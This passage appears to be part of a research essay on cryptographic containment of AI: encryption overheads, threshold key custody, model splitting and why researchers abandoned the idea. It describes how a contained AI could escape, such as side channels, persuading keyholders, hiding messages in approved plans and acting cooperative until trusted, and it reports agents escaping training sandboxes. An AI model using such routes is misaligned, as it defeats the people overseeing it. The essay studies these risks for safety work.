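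All these times are for reading a short prompt. Writing an answer takes much longer because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for Llama 3 8B to just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

A box would need more computation than any of these systems because those systems encrypt only the user's data. The company running the model can read the weights, which is acceptable if the aim is to keep a patient's records private from the company. In a box, the weights are the dangerous program, and Christiano's reduction requires that the host can't tell them from harmless weights. The host would then have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which has substantially higher overhead, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*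 (2026). Cerium's compression wouldn't help, because it relies on patterns in the weights and works only if the host can read them.

The systems also rely on the user for a step that a box can't leave to its owner. In the one by Fan and colleagues, the user's computer converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers before encrypting it. When a model writes, each token it produces must also be converted. A boxed AI would have to do this under encryption, or the owner would have to decrypt each token with the secret key while the AI was still running, which Christiano's procedure was designed to avoid.

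Encrypted training is much further from being practical. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer BERT-style model, meaning they adjusted an already trained model to a new task. A batch of 16 examples took 650.6 seconds on an Nvidia H200 GPU, compared with 5,238 seconds for the previous best method on the same hardware. At about 41 seconds per example, 10,000 examples would take 4.7 days, even though most of the weights were unencrypted and didn't change. The encrypted model scored almost as well as an unencrypted one.

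*The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates how long encrypted fine-tuning would take for Qwen3-1.7B, based on an earlier experiment with a two-layer model. In that experiment, one pass through the data took 67.1 hours on eight GPUs, or 14.1 seconds per example for each layer. Qwen's layers are about seven times as large and there are 28 of them, so each example would take about 2,820 seconds. A million examples would take 89 years at that speed. *HE-OFT* (2026), which presents a system for fine-tuning a model on data from several organizations, treats encrypted training as impractical at this scale. Each organization instead trains on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only the result.

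### What special chips could change

In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip designed for FHE. According to Privacy Guides' *Intel's Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026), it performed seven key operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In one demonstration, a voter checked an encrypted ballot against an encrypted database. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* (2026) reports that this took an Intel Xeon processor 15 milliseconds and Heracles 14 microseconds. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take the Xeon 17 days and Heracles 23 minutes.

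These figures compare Heracles with an ordinary processor that is also running FHE, so they don't measure how close encrypted computing is to the speed of an unencrypted AI. If FHE on an ordinary processor has an overhead of a million, a chip that is 5,000 times faster reduces it to 200 relative to unencrypted computation on an ordinary processor. But in Cerium's tests, the unencrypted Llama ran 75 times as fast on a B200 GPU as on an ordinary processor. Relative to the GPU, the chip's overhead would be 15,000, which is no better than what GPUs running FHE already achieve.

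Specialized chips may still beat GPUs by a modest factor. Eight B200 GPUs running Cerium were about as fast as CraterLake, an FHE chip that exists only in simulation, and 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon-8, the fastest simulated design in the comparison. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls Heracles more of a "proof-of-concept" than a chip that is already useful.

The LessWrong post accepts that several breakthroughs in chips and algorithms might reduce the overhead to a factor of between 10 and 100, but argues that ordinary AI hardware will improve too. That is a good argument about the most advanced models, which always use the best hardware available. It matters less to an owner who wants one particular question answered, because the cost of answering it under encryption falls whenever FHE gets faster, even if unencrypted computing improves just as much.

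### Why MPC is not cheap at a distance

The threefold slowdown in Terrisse's demonstration, which makes MPC seem much faster, leaves out the time messages take to travel between separate computers. He simulated all three computers on one machine, where sending a message took no longer than copying a number. He argued that the slowdown would stay at a constant factor however long the program ran. That holds for the number of arithmetic operations, but the running time also depends on message delays.

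Multiplication was slow even on one machine. Terrisse also ran two simpler patterns, each on a row of 256 cells. The one that uses only XOR, which needs no messages, ran at about 133,000 steps per second. The one that also uses AND ran at about 4,000.

He recommended placing the computers at least a kilometer apart, because researchers have confirmed unintended signals between machines up to 87.5 meters apart. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, so if a computation needs a billion sequential rounds, its messages spend about 56 minutes in transit. If the computers were on opposite sides of the Earth, a signal traveling in a straight line at the speed of light would take 0.043 seconds, and a billion rounds would take about 16 months. Real cables follow the surface and carry signals at about two thirds of that speed, so the total would be over three years.

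Terrisse suggested several ways to reduce delays. The holders can prepare their shared random numbers in advance, which leaves one exchange per multiplication instead of three. They can process all the multiplications in a layer together. With more than three holders, they can also complete several layers between exchanges.

A computation could plausibly need a billion rounds. A language model that needs 10,000 rounds per token would reach that number after 100,000 tokens. If the parties holding the shares are one kilometer apart, the distance adds only 33 milliseconds per token, which is small compared with the other overhead. If they are on opposite sides of the Earth, it adds at least seven minutes per token. An owner who wants governments on different continents to hold the shares would therefore have to accept a much slower model.

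The amount of data exchanged is a separate problem. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications per token. Martic and colleagues give a figure of 16 bytes per multiplication, so the holders would exchange 128 gigabytes for every token, which takes about 100 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. They can exchange far less by adding up many products locally first. If every sum contains 4,096 products, the total falls to about 31 megabytes, plus whatever the network's nonlinear functions require.

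Real systems still slow computation by much more than Terrisse's factor of three. PUMA, an MPC system that Fan and colleagues discuss, ran a Llama model with 7 billion weights in five minutes, according to its developers. Cerium takes about as long to run a slightly larger model under FHE, but the hardware and tasks differed too much to say which method is faster.

### How much overhead a developer might accept

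Martic and colleagues ruled out both methods for training large networks, but wrote that in many cases they would be "happy to pay for the additional overhead". Their example was health care, where privacy rules may leave no other way to train a model. A developer with a dangerous AI could be in a similar position if encryption were the only safe enough way to question it.

Let *C* be the cost of running the AI unencrypted and *k* the overhead, so that the box adds (*k* − 1)*C*. Suppose that an escape would cause a loss of *L*, and that the box lowers the probability of an escape by *d* compared with an ordinary sandbox. The box is then worth its price if

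(*k* − 1)*C* < *dL*.

If an escape would cost $1 trillion and the box lowers its probability by one in 10,000, the developer should be willing to pay up to $100 million for the box. For a single question that costs $10,000 to answer unencrypted, this justifies an overhead of about 10,000 times. For a training run that costs $100 million, it justifies only doubling the price. The $1 trillion and the one in 10,000 are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real values. Whatever they are, the cheaper the unencrypted computation, the larger the overhead they justify.

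Time may be a tighter limit than money. At a 10,000-fold overhead, an hour of computing takes almost 14 months, and extra GPUs shorten this only as far as the work can be split among them. The best candidates are therefore short computations whose answers will still be useful a year later, such as the search for a mathematical proof. Encryption would make a model far too slow to help defend a network against attacks in progress.

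The sums also hold only if the developer counts the whole loss. If an escape would cost the world $1 trillion but the developer only $10 billion, the developer would pay at most $1 million for the box, and the acceptable overhead for the $10,000 question falls to a factor of about 100.

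## Who would hold the keys

If the encryption holds and somebody is willing to pay for it, the AI can affect the world only through whoever has the secret key. That person decides what the AI works on and who sees the results. Trask counted this as a benefit. In the passage from his tutorial reproduced in *Building Safe A.I*, he wrote that encryption creates "a valuable power imbalance between a user and a superintelligence". Holding the key also gives the user power over other people.

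The LessWrong post that rejects boxing because of its overhead also argues that successful boxing would be dangerous, because the better the containment works, the fewer people have access to the AI. Whoever controlled the keys and the safety tests would decide whether and when to release a superintelligence. According to the post, this could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI even if those people meant well, because no single organization should have that much leverage.

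One reply is that a company with an unencrypted model already has more power than a keyholder would. The company can run the model at full speed, copy it, and ask it anything. Encryption makes the model thousands of times slower, and an arbiter may block most of its answers.

That is a good reply if the model does what its developer wants. But nobody controls an unencrypted Hal, and a sensible owner would never run it. A working box would give the owner a power nobody had before, by letting them get answers from an AI that was previously too dangerous to use. Even Christiano's narrowest example, an AI that may only return prime factors, would let its owner read messages protected by RSA.

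Encryption also removes some ordinary checks on the owner. Engineers who run an unencrypted model can find out what their employer is asking it, and can refuse to help or tell a journalist. If the model is encrypted, the security proof guarantees that the engineers hosting it can't tell a question about cancer from one about weapons. The objection that encryption concentrates power in whoever holds the keys therefore still stands. The comparison with a misaligned AI is a guess, though, because people who misuse a boxed AI can still lose an election or change their minds.

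### Three keys out of five

The usual remedy is a threshold key. Suppose five organizations each hold a share and any three can decrypt.

Any three of the five organizations can open the box, so 16 coalitions can do it: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and all five together. Blocking it also takes three, because if three organizations refuse, only two are left. Two governments among the five therefore could not use the AI by themselves or stop the other three from using it.

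In general, if opening the box takes *m* of *n* holders, blocking it takes *n* − *m* + 1. Raising the threshold by one makes misuse harder and deadlock easier. To see by how much, suppose each of the five holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of losing their share or refusing to cooperate:

| Holders needed to open | Holders needed to block | Chance that corrupt holders can open it | Chance of deadlock |
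|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

More holders can reduce both risks. If four of seven holders must agree to open the box, it also takes four to block it, but the owner has to find seven trustworthy organizations and get four of them to act on every request.

Deadlock happens even to experts. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an online vote held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the count required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association announced that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result, in a statement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). It decided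 to vote again with a threshold of two out of three. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that two trustees could now collude, and recommended three out of five.

The cryptologists could hold another election. If the people holding the key to a boxed AI lost too many shares of it, nothing dangerous would get out, but they might lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They would therefore be tempted to keep a spare copy of the key, and whoever had the spare could open the box alone.

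In Christiano's scheme, the owner has the source code of the AI, Hal, before encrypting it, and would still have that code after dividing the key among several holders. Either the other holders must trust the owner to delete it, or the AI must be trained under encryption from the start, which takes far more computation. Someone also has to create the key, unless the holders use a protocol to generate it jointly.

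Multi-party computation divides control differently, because the participants hold shares of the AI itself. The five-computer version of Terrisse's design, from *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, hides each bit on a curve with an *x*² term. Multiplying two such curves gives one with an *x*⁴ term. It takes five points to determine that curve, so all five computers must take part in every multiplication. Any one participant can therefore stop the AI, and any three can steal it and run it elsewhere. Other protocols keep the program secret unless every participant colludes, but they again rely on computational assumptions.

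### A message that persuades every holder

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum proposal, combines a threshold key with encryption and obfuscation. A quorum of secret custodians would have to approve everything that goes into or comes out of an encrypted AGI. If they saw it behaving badly, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. With a threshold of three out of five, they would have to destroy three shares, because destroying only two would leave enough for a quorum.

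One reply was that a power switch in the server room, with a key for each of several people, would do almost as well. The proposer rightly answered that a thief could get around the switch by copying the model, whereas an encrypted copy is useless without the key. Keeping the custodians anonymous would make them harder to threaten, but the public couldn't know who controlled the AI.

Other replies said that people were the weakest link. The proposer agreed, and called the scheme "a marginal improvement over a physical kill switch".

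A threshold protects against one bribed, careless or gullible custodian, and it helps when an argument works on only some people. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five custodians, it has a 0.86% chance of persuading three or more. But the custodians all read the same output, so if there is a 10% chance that the AI has found an argument that works on everybody, the risk is 10% whether the threshold is one or five. The argument needn't be a trick; one commenter imagined an AI that seems so benevolent and helpful that people willingly let it run the world.

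The custodians also have to vote on an answer while it is still encrypted. They can consider the question and the arbiter's verdict, but they can't read the answer without exposing themselves to it. It might be safer to show the answer only to someone else. The AI would then have to persuade that reader, who would have to persuade three custodians who had not read it. This works only if the custodians refuse to be told what the answer said.

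### Splitting the network instead of the key

People may also want joint control of a model that isn't dangerous. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives the example of several organizations that pool their data, computers or researchers to build a model and want to share the profits. A company might also share control with an outside party to prove that it is following a law, because the outsider would then know how and when the company used the model.

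Martic and colleagues asked whether two or more parties could train a neural network together so that each had to consent every time anyone trained or used it, an arrangement they called *shared model governance*. Homomorphic encryption could do this if the parties divided the key, and multi-party computation could do it if they divided every weight. Martic and colleagues ruled out both methods for large networks because of the overhead, and instead proposed giving each party some of the network's layers, unencrypted.

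In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Alice runs an example, such as a photograph, through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the network's answer with the correct one, and calculates how to adjust his weights.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which show how changes in her activations would affect the error.
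5. Alice uses them to adjust her weights.

To use the finished network, Alice and Bob only need to pass an input from her to him. Either can prevent its use by refusing to take part. The arrangement adds almost no computation, but Bob might try to replace Alice's layer with one of his own.

Martic and colleagues measured how hard it would be to restore a model with missing weights. They assumed that the attacker has everything else, including all the training data or a simulator of the environment in which an agent learned. The attacker fills the gap with random numbers and retrains the network. The *hardness of model completion* is the number of training steps this takes with the fastest retraining method available, divided by the number the original training took to reach the same performance. It can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always start from scratch.

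The attacker may settle for a network that is slightly worse. For a fraction α of the original improvement, the target is

target error = α × (best error) + (1 − α) × (error before training).

Suppose training reduced a network's error from 100% to 40%. For α = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%. If the original training took 10,000 steps to reach 52% and the attacker needs 800, the hardness is 0.08.

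### How hard it is to replace a missing layer

In the experiments, AlexNet and ResNet50 learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA performed tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds.

The researchers removed one layer or block at a time and tried up to four ways of restoring it. They retrained the whole network, retrained only the missing part, replaced that part with a larger one, or started from a different kind of random numbers. Retraining everything usually worked best. The table gives the range across the removed parts, using the median of several runs and the better of the first two methods:

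| System | Cost of full recovery | Cost of recovering 80% of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, without the agent's saved experience | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, with the saved experience | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90%) |

Full recovery often took about 40% of the original training. For a network that cost $100 million to train, that would be $40 million, which might deter a small company but not a government. An attacker who only wanted most of the ability could spend much less. ResNet50 was especially easy to restore to the 80% level. It is a *residual* network, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so less depends on any one block. Today's large language models have the same kind of structure, which suggests they would be poor candidates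 for splitting.

Holding more of the weights doesn't give a party more protection. Replacing A3C's first layer, which has 8,192 weights, took 66% of the original training, while replacing a later layer with 144 times as many weights took 33%. An early layer matters more because every later layer depends on its output. Making AlexNet's layers 50% wider or narrower didn't significantly change the amount of training needed either.

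Martic and colleagues concluded that reinforcement-learning systems are harder to complete than image classifiers. An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it no longer generates the experience it needs to learn from. Rainbow's results support this explanation, because retraining took much less computation when the attacker had the record of the trained agent's last million moves. But three of A3C's six layers could be recovered with 33% or less of the original training, which is less than any part of either image classifier required.

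All these figures are upper limits, as the paper stresses, and much faster methods probably exist. Some of the AlexNet results seem to reflect the researchers' schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Recovering 90% of AlexNet's improvement took exactly half the original training for every layer, in every run. The researchers first reduced the rate after 60,000 batches of pictures in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. Both networks probably reached the target just after the reduction, so an attacker who made it earlier might have finished sooner.

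A real attacker might also have saved the messages. Suppose part of Alice's layer computes 3*x* + 5*y*, and Bob knows both the inputs and the activations she sends him. The input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 5, so he learns both weights from two examples, without retraining. Real layers are larger and include nonlinear functions, but Bob would see a great many examples. Martic and colleagues didn't test the use of saved activations, but mentioned it as a topic for later research.

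Splitting a network requires everyone's consent, so it also carries the highest risk of deadlock. If Alice loses her layer, Bob has to do as much retraining as a thief would. The paper suggests designing networks to be easy to complete, for robustness, or hard to complete, for security, but one network can't be both.

Model splitting also doesn't contain the AI. Alice's and Bob's computers run their layers unencrypted, so Christiano's proof that the AI can't affect its host doesn't apply. It could still give several parties a veto over a model they already considered safe to run.

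### Shared governance since 2018

A 2024 survey of open technical problems in AI governance found relatively little work on model splitting for shared governance, and called for demonstrations that it could work. SplitNN, a similar method, also divides a network's layers, but does so to keep data private. Researchers had also used homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation mostly for privacy, and the survey called for demonstrations of shared governance using either.

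The survey's other option was a secure enclave. The parties would agree on a program that runs the model only when all of them approve, and the chip would attest that it was running that program. The survey called the approach hypothetical.

OpenMined, the open-source project Trask worked on, has since prototyped an interface for such an arrangement. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of the work, describes screens on which several institutions vote on an AI evaluation and each can veto it. The designer found that institutions were interested in enclaves, but that the technology did little to help them negotiate whom to trust. No developer is publicly known to have placed a leading model under this kind of joint control.

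## Why researchers turned to other work

Christiano started the discussion in 2010 and later concluded that encrypting an AI wasn't a good use of money. He seems to have said so in a forum thread about a proposed bounty for a form of FHE fast enough to run an AI and secure without any unproved assumption. One reply is almost certainly his, because the writer explains his thinking at the time of the 2010 post. He had been amused by the idea of "encryption protecting us from the data instead of the other way around", before he had "really gotten into AI safety". The thread dates from 2019 at the earliest, since another participant recalled what specialists had thought of FHE schemes about ten years before, and Gentry found the first one in 2009.

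Christiano didn't withdraw his security argument, but he doubted that side-channel attacks by an extremely sophisticated AI, the danger FHE guards against, would be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI broadly or use it in risky ways internally, and he thought this would cause a lot of trouble well before a very tightly restricted AI could be transformative.

He also thought encryption would require too much extra computation, and said that even a factor of 10 "seems like pushing it a whole lot". In 2010 he had guessed that encrypted programs might eventually take 10 times as long on 20 times as many processors, which is 200 times the computation, or 20 times the factor he later objected to.

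He expected developers to guard against side channels with more mundane protections that cost orders of magnitude less. He also wanted them to be careful about what they did with an AI's outputs and about letting it pursue plans that nobody understands. Another participant described a setup that people could already build. Isolated test hardware would sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Data would enter through a data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, and the operators would fully reset the hardware after each test.

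Security without unproved assumptions seemed "wildly out of reach" to Christiano. It would be a more ambitious result than settling P versus NP, which he hoped was much harder than making AI safe. Someone else wrote that people should be very happy if they could solve AI alignment by assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. Several participants also saw no need for a bounty, because FHE already had commercial uses that attracted capable researchers. The proposal's one enthusiast didn't answer the point about overhead, but thought policymakers would like containment because it is easy to explain and wouldn't make any country fall behind in AI.

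### What a sealed AI can't do

An AI that can send email, write companies' software and talk to millions of people could do serious damage with fairly modest abilities. An AI whose owner decrypts only a few checked bits of its output has to be much more capable to be useful. If AI improves gradually, widely used systems will therefore become dangerous before sealed ones become useful. Cryptographic containment will then come too late to help if developers have failed to make the widely used systems safe, and may be unnecessary if they have succeeded.

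This argument for Christiano's position depends on how much usefulness an AI loses when its owner cuts it off. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, a cryptography professor argues that nobody can perfectly isolate *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and still get useful work from them. Agents look things up online, query databases and run other programs, and an internet connection carries information out as well as in. The professor compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls force all traffic through the gate, where someone still has to check it.

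Encryption strengthens containment but leaves the AI's output channel open. When an encrypted agent searches the web, someone with the key has to decrypt its request, and that request is an output. An agent that sends 200 requests of 500 characters each during one task outputs 800,000 bits. In the earlier example, the bound on risk gave no guarantee at 30 bits.

The owner could instead give the box its own copy of the documents the AI might need. But the host can't see which document the AI wants, so it has to process all of them at every lookup. In 2010, one of Christiano's readers noticed the same problem with computer memory. If a program has 500 megabytes of memory and the host mustn't learn which location it uses, each access involves all 500 million locations.

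Selling the AI's services creates a similar difficulty, because a company serving a million people has to show them a million answers, mostly in ordinary language, that no arbiter can certify.

Since 2022, companies have released their models in ways that a box would rule out. OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public website in November 2022 and connected it to the web and other companies' software in 2023. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, so anyone could download and run them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by viewing the screen, moving the pointer and typing. By 2026, Meta was offering Muse, a personal agent that people can trust with their data and errands. According to the professor, Meta runs Muse in a container, keeps users' credentials where the model can't reach them, and uses programs outside the container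 to allow or block its actions. Christiano expected developers to prefer cheap protections like these.

The main counterevidence is that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the ordinary sandboxes in which the company was training and testing them, so containment can evidently matter before a product reaches any customer. But Christiano had allowed for trouble from AI used inside a firm, and the professor thinks OpenAI secured its systems so poorly that nobody can tell whether good ordinary isolation would have worked. Encryption would also have been an odd remedy, because much of the training was meant to teach agents to use tools and networks.

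Narrow, checkable answers have become valuable sooner than Christiano's argument suggests, which is a better reason to doubt his timing. The same blog discusses an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Claude Mythos, then an unreleased Anthropic model, found the attack, which roughly halves HAWK's bits of security and will probably keep it from becoming a standard. The attack's code runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK that the scheme's designers had published as a challenge, so a simple program could check the result.

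Mythos didn't work under anything like Christiano's restrictions, so a sealed AI might not have found the HAWK attack. But the attack shows that an AI can produce an important result in a form an arbiter could check. The argument from usefulness is therefore strong against boxing a general assistant, but much weaker against boxing a system that searches for proofs or attacks on ciphers.

### Encryption also hides the AI from researchers

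A sealed AI is hard to study as well as hard to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* in 2014 or later. The survey calls for a container that AI builders would choose to use. It would allow the same experiments as an open computer, work on different hardware, feel familiar, and not slow the AI down too much. It would also allow "detailed debugging and inspection" of the AI inside.

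They wanted inspection because a good container doesn't make an AI honest. An AI with goals unlike ours might behave well in the container until people trusted it enough to use its work. Its owners would need to understand its thinking well enough to notice when it stopped cooperating, or was about to. FHE prevents this, because an engineer can't see what Hal is planning through a host that can't distinguish Hal's code from a harmless program.

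The owner could still run fixed tests. Just as the arbiter checks Hal's encrypted output, a monitoring program could examine Hal's encrypted memory and produce an encrypted alarm bit. Suppose the owner decrypts this bit once a minute for a day and destroys Hal at the first alarm. Hal can then influence the owner only by choosing the minute in which the alarm goes off, or by never setting it off, so it has 1,441 possible messages. If a randomly chosen message has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, the worst message has at most about a 1.4-in-a-million chance.

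But as with the arbiter, someone has to write the monitor in advance and trust it to hold up against a hostile superintelligence. Much research on the inside of neural networks is more exploratory. A researcher sees an odd pattern, changes the input, and looks again. Under encryption, each look requires the key, and the AI may have arranged what the researcher sees.

Day-to-day development is just as hard to combine with encryption. The professor quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of researchers building training environments, adding tools and changing software as they go. The engineer also has to find out what a model is doing in perhaps thousands of environments at once, and stop a run that has gone wrong. With an encrypted AI, staff would have to lay out the whole computation in advance and could monitor it only through tests they had already thought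 of.

Evaluations are a separate problem because they work best when an agent doesn't know it's being tested, and the professor points out that sealing an agent off makes the test obvious. The cause is the isolation, since Hal can't detect the encryption. An encrypted AI in a convincing simulated world might be easier to fool than an agent in a bare sandbox, but someone would have to build that world and run it under encryption too.

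In 2010, Hal was a hypothetical AI, and the question was how to run it safely. A few years later, researchers had real networks that they could inspect and retrain, and these were too weak to threaten anyone. Encrypting them would have hidden what the researchers wanted to learn, in order to guard against a danger the networks didn't yet pose.

### How surveys and research plans treated the idea

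Christiano wrote in 2010 that nobody had worked on the problem before because cryptographers didn't care about unfriendly AI, and people who cared about friendly AI didn't think this approach was viable. He called homomorphic encryption "an unnecessarily huge hammer" borrowed from a more ordinary problem, and was confident that capable people could find something far more efficient if they took an interest.

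Few researchers took up cryptographic containment. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the contributors ask how a container might limit an AI's side effects on hardware. In parentheses, they ask whether some variant of homomorphic encryption could make the physical effects of running code impossible to predict or exploit, which is close to Christiano's reason for using FHE. The survey gives far more space to virtual machines, debuggers, log files and ways to keep operators from being manipulated. Its contributors included Jim Babcock and János Kramár, who later wrote the containment guidelines with Yampolskiy.

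The 2018 literature review summarized Trask's tutorial in four sentences, in a section headed "Other" that also covered automatic tripwires and systems that reason about their own reasoning. In the same chapter, corrigibility, security, intelligibility and safe learning have their own headings. Terrisse still thought the idea seemed important when he first read the passage, but he forgot about it until April 2023, when he realized in a programming class that protecting a website from a malicious user resembles boxing a superintelligence.

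David Dalrymple made encrypted boxing an optional part of his research plan. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he explains how his proposed system, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem. A boxed superintelligence would produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods, and would have to prove that each plan meets a written safety specification. A program would check the proof. If the AI couldn't prove enough, the plan would stay in the box. A reply in the comments calls this failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" means a sudden runaway gain in an AI's power.

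This design has the same parts as Christiano's, with an untrusted AI, a simple checker and a narrow exit. Dalrymple relied mostly on other tools to keep the box closed:

| Danger | Dalrymple's main protection | Would encryption help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI hacks the software around it | Formal proofs that the software has no such flaws | Yes |
| Information reaches the AI through timing or other accidents | Computations that always run in exactly the same way | Yes, if the host computes correctly |
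| The AI hides a message in an approved plan | Limits and penalties on the plan's complexity | No |
| Intruders try to carry the AI off | Guarded hardware that erases itself | Yes, if the intruders don't have the key |
| The AI signals through heat or radio waves | Strict control over who can get near the hardware | Yes |

Dalrymple cited HACMS as evidence that unhackable isolation is possible. HACMS was a program of DARPA, the US military research agency, that produced formally verified software. He wrote that this approach needs no homomorphic encryption "or other gadgets with substantial runtime overhead", unless people are worried about side channels out of the box. He considered his other measures roughly sufficient, but wrote that civilization could wait until cryptographic boxing became practical if it wanted to "go the extra mile".

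Formal verification becomes cheaper relative to encryption the more a developer computes, because the developer pays for the proofs once but pays for encryption on every operation. Suppose that verifying the software costs $1 billion and encryption multiplies the cost of computing by 10,000. Encryption then adds $9,999 to every dollar of computing, so verification is cheaper for anyone whose computing would cost more than about $100,000 unencrypted. The $1 billion is invented, but at that overhead verification would be cheaper for any large AI project even if it cost $100 billion. A developer who chooses verification does give up protection against physical effects that the proofs about software don't cover.

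Other researchers sought mathematical guarantees about the AI's goals. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy set out a research program that applies learning theory to AI alignment. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a hypothetical protocol that would reliably learn what its user values and act on it. A box would add much less safety to an AI with such a guarantee.

Christiano's own work went in the same direction. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five practical problems about accidents in machine learning, none of which is about containing an AI. Two of them are avoiding harmful side effects and preventing *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The others are supervising a system when feedback is hard to get, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable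 in unfamiliar situations.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Two of his co-authors, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, wrote the paper on shared model governance with Trask a year later. By 2021 Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center to work on aligning future systems with human interests (Filan, 2021). Trask kept working on encrypted computation but applied it to private audits of AI.

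### Lost argument, cost, incentives or lost interest

Critics won some of the arguments. They persuaded Christiano that his scheme for rewarding and punishing a series of AIs wouldn't work, and nobody answered Yudkowsky's doubts about a test for friendliness. But neither point affects the encryption or its use for problems with a single checkable answer. In 2023 Dalrymple still thought cryptographic boxing would add some safety, which suggests that nobody had refuted it.

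Nobody developed the 2010 proposal further because its authors left it, but that explains little by itself. Christiano was free to continue and chose other problems. He had never strongly advocated the proposal, as the disclaimer in his second post shows.

Terrisse kept working on the idea, though with modest hopes. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* supposes that someone has built the box, proved its secrecy, and convinced thousands of cryptographers that it is sound. Even then, he puts the probability that a superintelligence could find a flaw at about 95%. He worked on the remaining 5% because unconditional proofs of safety seem possible for controlling an AI but nearly impossible for giving it good goals. He still thought alignment was more promising if the first superintelligence is a long way off. His position is consistent, but few researchers would choose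 to spend their careers on work with such low odds.

Commercial incentives probably explain companies' choices better than researchers' choices. The LessWrong post that rejects boxing because of its overhead also argues that companies develop AI to deploy it, so the laboratories best able to build a cryptographic box have the strongest financial reasons not to. Even a tenfold overhead would require a laboratory to find ten times its current computing budget. According to the post, no company is likely to do this voluntarily, and no regulator could require it.

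OpenAI's troubles in 2026 fit this account. The cryptography professor, who is outside the company, thinks no security team had clear authority over its training runs. The professor finds this unsurprising because OpenAI plans to make money from machine learning, "whereas security is mostly annoying". A company that neglects inexpensive containment is unlikely to pay for containment that multiplies its computing bill.

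But this applies to every expensive precaution, so it can't explain why encryption attracted so little study. Academics and nonprofits study many things that no company would buy. Martic and Leike considered encryption for shared governance while working at DeepMind, a commercial laboratory. Commercial demand also helped pay for FHE research, though mainly for systems that hide customers' data from the company running the model and do not contain the model itself.

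Overhead is the explanation with the most direct support. Christiano, Dalrymple, and Martic's group all gave it as a reason not to use encryption, and it is the central argument of the LessWrong post. They considered encryption for purposes ranging from containing a superintelligence to sharing a harmless model, and reached similar conclusions over a period of years in which FHE became much faster.

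In the bounty thread, Christiano first doubted that a tightly boxed AI would matter, and then objected to the computational overhead. People will accept a thousandfold overhead if enough depends on the computation, but Christiano expected most of the danger to come from systems that nobody would think of boxing, so even a modest overhead seemed not worthwhile. Dalrymple, who did want a superintelligence in a box, objected less to encryption and was prepared to wait for it.

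The evidence for these explanations is thin. Christiano gave his later view in a few paragraphs about someone else's bounty, and he may have had other reasons he didn't mention. People who comment on a post about encrypted AI are more interested in the subject than most researchers, and those who read the 2010 post and thought no more about it left no record of why. An AI company could also have studied the idea privately and rejected it for reasons it never made public. The documents are better evidence that the idea always had few supporters than that any particular objection drove them away.

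## Cryptography for checking claims about AI models

In 2017 Trask suggested that people might one day use encryption to control a superintelligence. He has since applied the same tools to the problem of letting outsiders check a company's claims about its AI, such as its score on a safety test, without seeing the company's secrets.

Cryptography is better suited to checking claims about AI models than to containing an AI. A program can check whether a model answered 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an AI is friendly. The company making the claim already has the model's weights, so it can run the model unencrypted and only has to hide the weights from outsiders. The party likely to cheat is also a business trying to save money or look good. It may have a capable AI to help it, but if caught it could lose customers or be sued by them.

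### Claims that outsiders can check

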